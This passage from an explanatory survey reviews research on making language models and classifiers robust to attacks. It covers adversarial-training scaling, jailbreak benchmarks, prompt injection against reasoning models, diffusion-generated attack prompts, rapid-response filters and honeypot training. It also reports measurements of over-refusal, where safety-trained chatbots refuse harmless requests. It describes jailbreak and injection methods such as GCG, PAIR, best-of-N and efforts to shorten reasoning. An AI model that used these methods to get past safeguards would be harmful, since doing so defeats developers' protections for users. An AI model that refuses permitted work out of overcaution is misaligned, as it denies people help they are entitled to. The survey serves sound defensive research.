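Attacks that succeeded against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start. The failures contractors found also became less blatant. One of the worst in a small sample from the final classifier merely implied that a character's father had already died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves with different tactics, they found that the classifier still accepted more direct descriptions of injury. The doubling in effort applies to these contractors and their methods,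 and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise their writing style.

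## How does robustness change with rounds, computing power and model size?

Redwood Research's contractors needed about twice as long to break a classifier after three rounds of retraining. With automated attacks, researchers can measure how that effort grows over dozens of rounds and across models of very different sizes. Howe and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind. Retraining reliably made their classifiers harder to attack, while increasing model size alone did not. But the computing power needed for attacks rose more slowly than the computing power needed for defense.

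### The experiment

Howe and colleagues used two families of open-weight models. The ten Pythia classifiers range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. They were all trained on the same text with the same procedure, so they differ mainly in size. The Qwen2.5 models are newer and range from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights.

There were six classification tasks:

- spotting spam;
- judging whether a film review is positive;
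- picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations;
- picking the more harmless of two chatbot conversations;
- checking whether two passwords match;
- deciding which of two words is longer.

In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful questions.

The three attacks (random tokens, GCG and BEAST) all added tokens to the end of the input. BEAST builds a 25-token ending one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. It doesn't need the target's gradient.

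The researchers then put the classifiers through the retraining loop, with 200 newly attacked examples and 1,000 training examples per round. They aimed to use a similar amount of computation on each model, so the smallest Pythia model went through 60 rounds and the largest only five.

### Does size alone help?

Before retraining, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

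The chat models were the exception, since the larger ones consistently resisted GCG better than the smaller ones. They had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it.

Chance also has a large effect on robustness. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), Howe, Zając and colleagues used several copies of each Pythia model with up to about a billion weights, saved during the last 3% of its original training. They fine-tuned each copy on the same task and attacked it. Copies of the same model often differed widely in robustness, and these random differences could outweigh the effect of doubling the model's size, or sometimes even of increasing it tenfold. Their explanation is that training can produce many sets of weights that work equally well on ordinary inputs, but only some of these also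 resist attacks.

This makes single comparisons between a small and a large model unreliable. The main study repeated the fine-tuning at least three times per size, but each Pythia size had only one original training run, so the repeats don't measure how much a different original run would have changed the result.

A more recent comparison has the same difficulty. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses Across Seven Large Language Models*, sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven chatbots. Some prompts were plain requests, and others used role play, hypothetical framing, false commands or disguised text. The table shows the share of all answers counted as harmful by a judge model and by a simple rule that looked for refusal phrases.

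| Model | Weights (billions) | Judge model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 30.8% | 39.6% |
| Mistral | 7 | 62.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 29.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 17.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 18.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 26.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 20.0% | 11.2% |

Niloy and Rahaman conclude that model size does not significantly predict robustness, though larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers by the judge's count (rank correlation −0.64). With only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about ±0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The models also come from five companies that trained them differently, and the largest is less than five times the size of the smallest.

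The scoring matters at least as much as size. At least 49 of Llama 3.1's 102 apparent failures under the simple rule were refusals, which the rule missed because they contained curly apostrophes. The judge model's scores also have problems. Phi-4 was the judge, so it graded its own answers, and nobody had checked its labels against a reliable set of human labels. It rated only 2.6% of all answers as fully harmful, and the other answers it counted as failures were rated partly harmful.

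### What more rounds add

Retraining had a much clearer effect on robustness than model size did. On several of Howe and colleagues' tasks, five rounds of retraining cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

The robustness gains also held against a longer search than the classifiers had trained on. GCG used at most 64 search steps during training and 128 in the test.

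A longer search still breaks more inputs, however. Howe and colleagues found that the success rate p rises smoothly with the attacker's computation C, roughly following

log(p / (1 − p)) = a · log(C) + b,

where a and b depend on the model, task and attack. When p is small, this means that p is roughly proportional to C^a. If a were 0.5, an attacker who used four times as much computation would raise a success rate of 2% to about 4%. Retraining lowers the whole curve, but the formula has no point at which further searching stops paying off. A success rate below 5% therefore describes a classifier facing a particular amount of search. The measurements covered up to 128 GCG steps, so the formula may not hold for much longer searches.

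### Fewer rounds, more computation

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but those rounds took more computation in total. In the 2024 version of the study, for example, training a model with 44.7 million weights for four rounds took 1,250 small batches of examples, and training one with 17.6 million for eight rounds took 2,900. If the computation per batch is proportional to the number of weights, the larger model's four rounds took about 9% more computation than the smaller model's eight. This estimate excludes the computation used to find the attacks, which also rises with model size.

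The best model size depends on whether attack examples or computing power is scarcer. When people write the attacks, each example is expensive, so a large model that learns from fewer of them may be worth the extra computation. A small model is more economical if a program can generate attacks cheaply, provided the model can do the task.

Larger models may not learn faster from each round. Howe and colleagues found that models of different sizes improved at similar rates, and that large models kept any initial advantage without extending it. Large models may therefore need fewer rounds mainly because they start out more robust.

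The comparison by rounds also favours large models because the attacks they trained on reached more search steps in fewer rounds. The search grew from 8 to 64 steps over each model's schedule, regardless of the number of rounds. By round five, the largest Pythia model was training on 64-step attacks, while the smallest was still training on attacks of about 13 steps. These harder examples could account for some of the large models' apparent efficiency.

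In the 2024 experiments, attack success rates seemed to level off higher for small models than for large ones. After ten rounds on film reviews, a 30-step GCG attack still succeeded about half the time against the smaller models but less than 20% of the time against the larger ones. Howe and colleagues cautioned that the small models had received much less computation. The 2025 study gave small models many more rounds, and attack success rates against them also fell below 5%. The earlier plateau was therefore probably not a fixed limit, although the two studies also trained the models differently.

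### Attack costs and defence costs

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation spent on adversarial training against the computation an attacker then needs per input to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along an axis multiplies the amount by the same factor. If the points lie on a line with slope s, then

attack computation = c × (defence computation)^s,

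where c is a constant for that model and task. Doubling the defence computation therefore multiplies the attack computation needed by 2^s. With a slope of 1, both sides double together.

Suppose s is 0.5. Doubling the defender's computation raises the attacker's by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41. To double the computation an attacker needs, the defender has to use four times as much for training, and to increase it tenfold, a hundred times as much.

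Every slope that Howe and colleagues measured was below 1. Attacks therefore succeed more and more often if both sides keep doubling their computation. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The slope shows how fast the computation needed grows, but not which side needs more to begin with. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), who co-wrote the study, said that defence took orders of magnitude more computation than attack. But the developer trains the model once, while the plot gives the attacker's computation for a single input. If defending a spam filter takes 1,000 times as much computation as attacking it with one email, a spammer who attacks it with 1,000 different emails will use as much as the developer.

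### Could larger models reverse the advantage?

For a model of fixed size, the slopes imply that a defender can't stay ahead of an attacker through more adversarial training alone. But the whole line tended to move in the defender's favour as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

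With a slope of 0.5, a developer who spends 100 times as much on training makes attacks only ten times as expensive, so the ratio of defence cost to attack cost rises tenfold. Switching to a larger model would have to offset that increase before the defender gained anything.

Gleave was less optimistic in his talk. He called the balance between attack and defense "very offense dominated" and said that it changed little with model size, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets. His argument depends partly on the attacker's reward, since a spammer might spend ten times as much to break a filter that protects a hundred times as many inboxes.

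The study also measured whether attackers gain less from extra computation as models grow. In the formula for the attack success rate, a smaller value of *a* means they gain less. The table shows how *a* changed with the size of the Pythia models under GCG, before any adversarial training, as reported by Howe and colleagues. R² is the share of the variation in *a* that a straight-line fit explains.

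| Task | Change in a per tenfold increase in size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| Film reviews | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| Harmlessness | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| Word length | +0.07 | 0.02 |
| Passwords | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Attackers clearly got a lower return against larger models on two of the six tasks, but the relationship was weak or absent on the other four. Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took a similar number of attack steps to break. These models had no adversarial training, so the results don't rule out a clearer trend after such training, but they give little reason to expect one on every task.

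The plot is also based on an attacker who searches against the target model itself. If an ending found on a small model also works on a large one, the attacker avoids most of the computation that makes large models look safer.

Better training methods might help the defender more than model size does. Howe and colleagues point out that GCG is an inefficient way to generate training examples, and that perturbing embeddings or hidden states takes far less computation. A method that produced the same robustness with a hundredth of the computation would shift the line far in the defender's favour. It wouldn't by itself change the slope, so an attacker who kept adding computation could still catch up, though much later.

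### When the attack changes

Attackers will also use attacks that look different from the strange endings a spam filter was trained on. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on GCG endings, then tested them on attacks that changed either the search method or the position of the added text.

Robustness to GCG carried over well to BEAST, a weaker attack. Models of every size became harder to break with BEAST, roughly in proportion to their improvement against GCG.

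The position of the attack tokens mattered more. When the attack inserted them 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on spam. Smaller ones improved more slowly, and some stopped improving. Task difficulty also mattered. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model coped with the new position on spam, but not on the harder harmlessness task.

When the added text came at the start of the input, no model reliably kept its robustness. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once per model because it takes a lot of computation. Software can usually reuse its calculations for the tokens before a change, but a change at the start means recalculating everything after it. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the failure occurred across model sizes.

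These results suggest that the models learned where attacks appear as well as what they look like. A filter that has learned to ignore odd text at the end of an advertisement can still misclassify the message when similar text comes before the greeting. All of these tests used added tokens, so they provide little evidence about attacks that reword the whole message.

### Two opposite results for random tokens

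The 2024 and 2025 versions of the study report conflicting results about which models benefit from training on a weak attack. Both trained Pythia models on random endings and tested them against GCG.

In the 2024 version, larger models became clearly more robust, while those below about 100 million weights gained little. Howe and colleagues suggested that only the larger models could learn a general rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious.

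In the 2025 version, small models gained more robustness than larger ones, with GCG's success rate against them falling from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues now suggested that seeing any strange endings was enough to help a small model, while a large one had already learned to handle them and needed more sophisticated examples to improve.

The experiments differed in several ways:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
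|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples available for training | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Examples used in each round | All ordinary and attacked examples so far | 1,000, up to 80% of them attacked |
| Rounds of training on random tokens | 10 for every size | From 5 for the largest models to 250 for the smallest |
| GCG steps in tests of the early rounds | 10 | 128 |

The number of rounds could explain much of the disagreement. Small models that barely improved in ten rounds may have improved noticeably in 250, while large models had only a few rounds and a much stronger test. If so, large models gain more per round, but small ones gain more from a similar amount of computation. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers changed several things at once. Running the 2025 set-up with the same number of rounds for every model size would test it.

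Small models were not especially safe in either version of the experiment. A success rate just under 75% still means that GCG broke most of the inputs they had classified correctly. Both explanations came after the results, and each fits only one version, so neither is a good basis for predicting how larger models would behave.

### Spending computation on reasoning

A developer can also use more computation when the model answers instead of when it trains, by letting a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before its answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, without adversarially training them against the attacks.

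In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked part of the prompt that the attacker controlled. The attacker might fill it with many worked examples that all gave the answer 42. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number, its success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions planted in a web page.

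A little reasoning sometimes made models more vulnerable. When the attacker tried to make the model answer with seven times the correct number, models that hardly reasoned were fairly safe, apparently because they couldn't interpret the attacker's request. The attack's success rate rose with some reasoning and then fell with more.

Longer reasoning helped much less when the rule was unclear. In another test, an attacking model rephrased harmful requests up to 25 times, learning from each failure. It succeeded within a few tries however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to the scoring, since the target may be allowed to answer a request stripped of its harmful purpose.

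The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five reasoning settings without knowing which setting they faced. The attackers collected 20 successful prompts at each setting, and the researchers then tested each setting on the 80 prompts from the other four.

| Reasoning setting | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
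| Success of prompts found at other settings | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The longest setting doubled the number of attempts needed, much as retraining doubled the time Redwood's contractors needed. Even so, a person needed only about 23 attempts to succeed at that setting. The middle settings hardly differed, and each average comes from only 20 successes, so some of the variation may be chance.

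In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open-weight models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to about 75%. The prompts told the models not to follow such instructions, and the extra reasoning probably helped them apply that rule. Longer reasoning made little difference to how the models handled harmful requests.

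The benefit of longer reasoning can disappear if attackers can read the reasoning. Suppose a model has a secret password and each reasoning token has a 0.01% chance of revealing it. The chance of a leak is about 1% over 100 tokens but about 80% over 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning itself instead of the final answer, one model's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew. A password that appears in the reasoning has leaked, but an injected instruction that appears there may do no harm if the model never acts on it. Even if the reasoning is hidden, a model that can use tools while it reasons might act on the instruction before giving its final answer.

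Attackers can also try to cut a model's reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this and worked considerably better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. This attack is easier to notice than most because developers can watch for unusually brief reasoning.

Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning adds computation to every answer, including answers to harmless requests, but it doesn't require the developer to predict the attack. The two methods may work best together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, because the model can still identify what its instructions apply to. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar, so it should increase the benefit of extra reasoning. Consistent with this, less robust models began to benefit from extra reasoning when the researchers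 weakened the attack.

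## Does training on some attacks protect against others, and what does it cost?

Training a model on one kind of attack usually protects it against similar attacks but often leaves it vulnerable to different ones. Training on more varied prompts closes some of these gaps. For chatbots, the main drawback is that they refuse more harmless requests, even though their scores on knowledge tests barely change.

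### The coverage argument

Adversarial training searches for damaging changes only to the prompts in its training set. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves a gap because those prompts are only a small part of what people can write. A chatbot may resist an elaborate attack and still answer the same harmful request when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense.

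They describe the gap with two quantities. Let ℓ(x, y) be the highest loss that any allowed change to the prompt x can cause, where y is the harmful answer the model should avoid. Then:

- the empirical robust risk is the average of ℓ over the training set;
- the population robust risk is the average of ℓ over all prompts that lead to harmful answers, weighted by how often they occur in natural language.

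Suppose half of all such prompts are in the past tense and the training set contains none of them. After training, the model is safe around every prompt in the set but still fails on 30% of past-tense prompts. If it handles all other prompts, its failure rate is 0% on the training set and 15% over the population. A stronger search around the training prompts wouldn't find the past-tense failures.

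Even the population risk is an average over prompts, so a model with low population risk could still fail on a prompt that almost nobody would write by accident.

### Working backwards from the answer

Hu and colleagues find the missing prompts by starting from a harmful answer and generating prompts that could have led to it. This is awkward for an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can write the prompt when given only the answer.

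Their method, distributional adversarial training, has four steps:

1. Take 100 harmful requests from *HarmBench*, each with an answer that complies.
2. Have the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts for each answer.
3. Try these prompts on the target chatbot and keep the 16 per request that a judge model scores as most effective.
4. Perturb the embeddings of the chosen prompts and train the chatbot to refuse anyway, as in continuous adversarial training.

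The prompts come from a single search against the original chatbot, but the perturbations target the latest version. The method therefore combines one-off augmentation with attacks that are updated as the model changes.

Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from using diffusion-written prompts in place of real ones:

|population robust risk − robust risk on diffusion prompts| ≤ 2Mε

M is a limit on the size of the loss, and ε is the average total variation distance between the real prompts that precede a harmful answer and the ones the diffusion model writes. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With an ε of 0.1, even the best possible detector would correctly tell real prompts from diffusion-written ones only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

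The theorem assumes that ε is small but doesn't show that a real diffusion model meets that condition. Hu and colleagues note that the generated prompts vary in linguistic quality, so a detector might well do much better than 55%. If ε is close to 1, the bound is uninformative, because two losses between −M and M can't differ by more than 2M anyway.

The proof also differs from the experiments. It needs a loss with a fixed limit, but the researchers removed the cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues had placed on theirs. It concerns the average over everything the diffusion model might write, while the experiments used the 16 most effective prompts. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee the result.

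### A gap in earlier defences

Hu and colleagues tested several trained versions of Meta's Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests from a different benchmark. They used five attacks:

- GCG;
- PAIR, in which another language model revises the request over 20 steps;
- best-of-N, which tries 1,000 random versions with scrambled words and altered letters;
- repeated sampling, which draws 1,000 answers to the plain request;
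- prompts written by a diffusion model.

An attack counted as successful on a request if the judge model rated the answer to any of its tries as harmful. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded. Circuit Breakers is a defence that disrupts the hidden states associated with harmful answers.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated sampling | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
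|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit Breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MIXAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| Distributional | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

Continuous training cut GCG's success rate from 39% to 4%, but diffusion-written prompts still succeeded 88% of the time. The other earlier defences were also vulnerable to these prompts. *MIXAT* reported that at least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests in its own tests on Llama3-8B, which used a different set of attacks. In the tests described here, the figure was 77%, and the diffusion-written prompts alone succeeded on all of those requests.

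Distributional training lowered the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded to 36%, but the comparison favours it because its training prompts came from the same generation method as the most successful test attack. The other four attacks together succeeded on at most 10 requests against MIXAT and at least 8 against distributional training, so distributional training had no clear advantage against them. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 75% of requests for MIXAT and 18% for distributional training, and nearly all of the difference again came from the diffusion prompts.

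The main tests also left out the translated and past-tense requests that motivate the paper. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that earlier methods left a large gap, but it does not show how much of that gap the new method closes beyond prompts written by a diffusion model.

There is some evidence that the prompts Hu and colleagues generated against Llama3-8B exploit a broad weakness. They worked on five other models, including two defended versions of Llama, much more often than GCG or best-of-N prompts did. Attacks that exploit one model's peculiarities would be unlikely to transfer so well. The prompts were also less similar to one another than those from GCG or best-of-N.

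### Which parts of the method matter?

Training on unperturbed diffusion prompts cut the success rate of other diffusion prompts to 23%, but best-of-N attacks still succeeded 88% of the time. Continuous training protected better against best-of-N than against diffusion prompts. Combining the two methods protected the model against both attacks, so varied prompts and a search around each prompt evidently fix different weaknesses.

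Raising the number of prompts per request from 1 to 16 also cut the success rate of diffusion attacks from 54% to 22%. The 22% is lower than the 32% in the table, perhaps because the models in this comparison were more cautious. They complied with about 40% of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal, compared with 46% for the model in the table.

The choice of prompts mattered even more than their number. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 prompts most likely to draw the harmful answer and another on the 16 least likely, adjusting the training so that both were equally willing to answer harmless requests. Diffusion attacks succeeded 22% of the time against the first model and 61% against the second. Training on one effective prompt per request protected the model better than training on 16 ineffective ones.

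Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must come from the part of natural language that tends to lead to harm, but they selected the prompts by their effect on the target chatbot, not by how natural they were. A simpler explanation is that a model learns little from an attack it already resists.

This seems to conflict with Kaushik and colleagues' finding that keeping only successful attempts made the training data worse. But Kaushik and colleagues compared the successes with a random sample, whereas Hu and colleagues compared the best prompts with the worst and kept the number of prompts per request the same, so selection couldn't remove whole topics.

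Regenerating attacks as the model changes also helps. *MIXAT* tested a version of its training in which every attack came from the original model. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr-7B, and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama3-8B. Distributional training might therefore improve if developers repeated the search for prompts on the retrained model.

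Some defences may not need training on varied attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) protects a model by selecting and rescaling some of its attention heads. When trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when the training also included human-written jailbreaks and GCG endings. Adjusting only a few heads may make it harder for the model to memorise what particular attacks look like, though the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

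### Transfer in search and reward models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts. A retriever finds relevant passages in a large collection, a reranker orders the best candidates, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers during training. Testing attacks on these models doesn't require a judge of harmfulness, because there is a clear test of success, such as whether an irrelevant passage reaches first place.

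Each kind of model was trained against several attacks and tested on all of them. Some attacks edited the text, either with random typos and word changes or with token swaps guided by the gradient. Others inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeded if the text's score went up. The table shows the average number of steps a gradient-guided attack needed and how often an inserted sentence raised the score. Failed searches count as 512 steps, the maximum.

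| Training | Reranker: steps | Reranker: insertions | Reward model: steps | Reward model: insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 21.1% | 94 | 2.33% |
| Typos and word changes | 106 | 23.0% | 176 | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 178 | 21.8% | 258 | 2.04% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 76 | 20.1% | 123 | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 52 | 0.20% | 142 | 0.03% |
| All four | 151 | 0.32% | 272 | 0.03% |

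Robustness carried over well among attacks that edit existing text. For example, training on typos and word changes made gradient-guided attacks on the reranker take 70% longer. But none of the three training methods that alter existing tokens or embeddings protected much against inserted sentences. Training on insertions almost eliminated that weakness, but it made the reranker slightly easier to break with token swaps. In the reward model, training on insertions helped against both attacks, so transfer depends on the model's task as well as on the attack.

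Combining all four methods gave the broadest protection. On a few attacks, the combination did slightly worse than specialised training, but it did much better on attacks that the specialised training had left out. Training on paraphrases, which gave a text and its rewording similar scores, added little robustness, and Tamber and colleagues left it out of the combination.

These gains mostly delayed the attacks. Gradient-guided swaps still succeeded 94.5% of the time against the combined reranker, down from 97.9%, and 64.7% of the time against the combined reward model, down from 95.3%. These rates are high partly because the searches were unusually long, with 256 candidates at each step.

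The combined training had little effect on ranking quality. The reranker's average score on search benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 62.4, while the reward model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. The robust reward models also seemed more useful for training chatbots. Training a chatbot with a reward model favours whatever answers score well, including bad answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. A judge model chose the answers of chatbots trained with a robust reward model about 46% of the time and those of chatbots trained with an ordinary one 39% to 43% of the time, with the rest ties.

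### Responding to new attacks

Since no training set covers every attack, a developer can also watch for new ones and update the defence quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (*Rapid Response*, 2024) simulated this with six jailbreak strategies, such as encoding a request or leading up to it over several messages. They gave the defence between one and 25 successful examples of each strategy.

Their best method retrained a filter that checks prompts before the chatbot reads them. For each strategy, another language model first wrote about 1,000 imitations that applied it to different harmful requests. The filter then trained on the original examples, these imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts.

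With one real example per strategy, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell more than 240-fold. For altered versions of each strategy, such as one using a different code, it fell more than 15-fold. Much of the benefit came from the imitations. Without them, attacks of both types succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% when the filter trained on the full set.

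The number of imitations mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. After one example, simple text-matching rules also blocked familiar attacks well, but they did worse on altered versions. This fits the coverage argument, since the filter had seen many ways of carrying out each strategy, while the rules looked for particular patterns of text.

The retrained filter rejected only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Peng and colleagues note that the increase may be larger on other harmless prompts, because the filter had trained on some from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations that they used for the test.

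The experiment shows how well a filter handles variations on strategies it has seen, but not how it handles a new, seventh strategy. The researchers also used prepared sets of attacks, so the results don't show how soon an attacker who kept probing the updated filter would get through. In practice, the developer can respond only after a jailbreak has succeeded and the developer has noticed it, so this approach works best when one harmful answer does little damage.

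### Making successful attacks less useful

Another way to prepare for unknown attacks is to reduce the harm they do when they succeed. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots so that an answer forced out by an attack would be less useful to the attacker. They define a honeypot as an answer that addresses a harmful request and looks harmful to many judge models but gives no workable instructions.

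The training makes both honeypots and truly harmful answers less likely, so the model should still refuse. It also adds a loss that favours the honeypot over the harmful answer:

−log σ( β · (s_honeypot − s_harmful − m) )

Here s is the average log-probability per token of each answer, m is the margin by which the honeypot's s should exceed the harmful answer's, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap between the two. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when s is much higher for the honeypot than for the harmful answer.

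Simko and colleagues added this training to two defences and tested each on two models against two kinds of attack. One defence directly lowers the probability of harmful answers until it falls below a threshold, and the other is Circuit Breakers. The attacks' average success rate across four judges, one of which looked specifically for usable instructions, fell in seven of the eight combinations. The table shows the four combinations with an adaptive attacker, a language model that revised its prompts using a judge's scores.

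| Model and defence | Four-judge average, before → after | Usable instructions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, threshold | 78.6% → 59.9% | 58.1% → 32.2% |
| Llama-3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 47.4% → 54.6% | 12.7% → 20.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B, threshold | 74.0% → 53.0% | 59.5% → 39.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 72.8% → 55.1% | 44.4% → 8.3% |

Simko and colleagues chose the settings for each defence by testing it on attacks that perturb embeddings. In the one failure, Llama-3 with Circuit Breakers, the setting that worked best against those attacks made the model more vulnerable to text prompts, so the protection did not transfer from one kind of attack to the other.

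The judge that looked for usable instructions was explicitly told to reject honeypots, so its verdicts might have been biased towards the method. Human ratings partly ease this concern. On a scale from 0 to 4, the rated usefulness of successful attacks on Qwen-3 fell from 2.43 to 1.71 with the threshold defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 with Circuit Breakers.

Too strong a preference for honeypots can be counterproductive. In a separate test of the threshold defence, a strong preference raised the rate of harmful answers from 58% to 66%, but lowered the share of those answers that were usable from 58% to 43%. Multiplying the two gives a usable harmful answer in about 29% of cases, down from 34% without the preference. A weak preference reduced this to about 25% because it made harmful answers slightly rarer and less useful.

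Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by at most about 1.5 points. The method makes automated attacks harder to run, since an attacker who relies on a cheap automated judge may not notice that the answers are useless. A person with relevant knowledge could still recognise these honeypot answers and keep trying.

### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, an over-cautious model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. One common test is XSTest, which *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes as a set of harmless prompts with sensitive keywords.

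The table shows how often Hu and colleagues' models complied with XSTest prompts, alongside their accuracy on the MMLU exam questions.

| Training | Llama3-8B: XSTest | Llama3-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B: XSTest | Qwen2.5-14B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 66.0% | 63.8% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| Continuous | 46.4% | 63.7% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| MIXAT with GCG | 45.6% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
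| Distributional | 46.4% | 63.9% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

Continuous and distributional training both lowered Llama's compliance from 66.0% to 46.4% and left its exam score almost unchanged. Exam questions rarely look like jailbreaks, so even an over-cautious model is unlikely to refuse them. A developer who checked only knowledge scores would miss most of the loss in usefulness.

The extra robustness from distributional training came with no losses for Llama beyond those from continuous training, but Qwen's compliance fell by another eight points. Qwen's accuracy on an easy set of science questions also fell, from 86.2% to 81.6%, while continuous training had barely changed it.

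Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, examined where over-refusal comes from. They sampled 64 answers from a chatbot to each of 5,000 harmful prompts, then kept the prompts that it sometimes answered safely and sometimes didn't. The harder half, those that most often drew a harmful answer, became training examples, each paired with one of the chatbot's own safe answers. In a second version, they alternated these with prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for something harmless. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

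| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Refused harmless lookalikes | Refused plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hard harmful prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hard harmful prompts and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Extra training on plain harmless prompts had a much smaller effect, so the harmful examples must have caused most of the over-refusal. The model seems to have learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak.

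The number of wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are jailbreak attempts and the rest are plain harmless requests. By these figures, training on hard prompts alone would prevent about nine harmful answers and cause about 2,700 additional wrongful refusals, roughly 290 for each harmful answer prevented. Adding lookalikes to the training would prevent about six harmful answers and cause about 970 additional wrongful refusals. Either might be worthwhile if the harmful answers were dangerous enough, but not if the main aim is to avoid rude replies.

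Choosing harmful examples involves a similar trade-off. When Gupta and colleagues mixed lookalikes with a random half of the harmful prompts instead of the hardest half, 7.9% of jailbreaks succeeded, but the model refused only 30.0% of harmless lookalikes. They suspect that the model learns finer distinctions from a broader range of examples.

Harmless training examples reduce over-refusal most when they resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the features of harmful prompts that trigger refusals and wrote 248 harmless prompts containing them. These reduced over-refusal much more than about 22,000 general instructions did. Similarly, a spam filter that had started blocking every message that mentioned a payment would learn more from genuine invoices than from birthday greetings.

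### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

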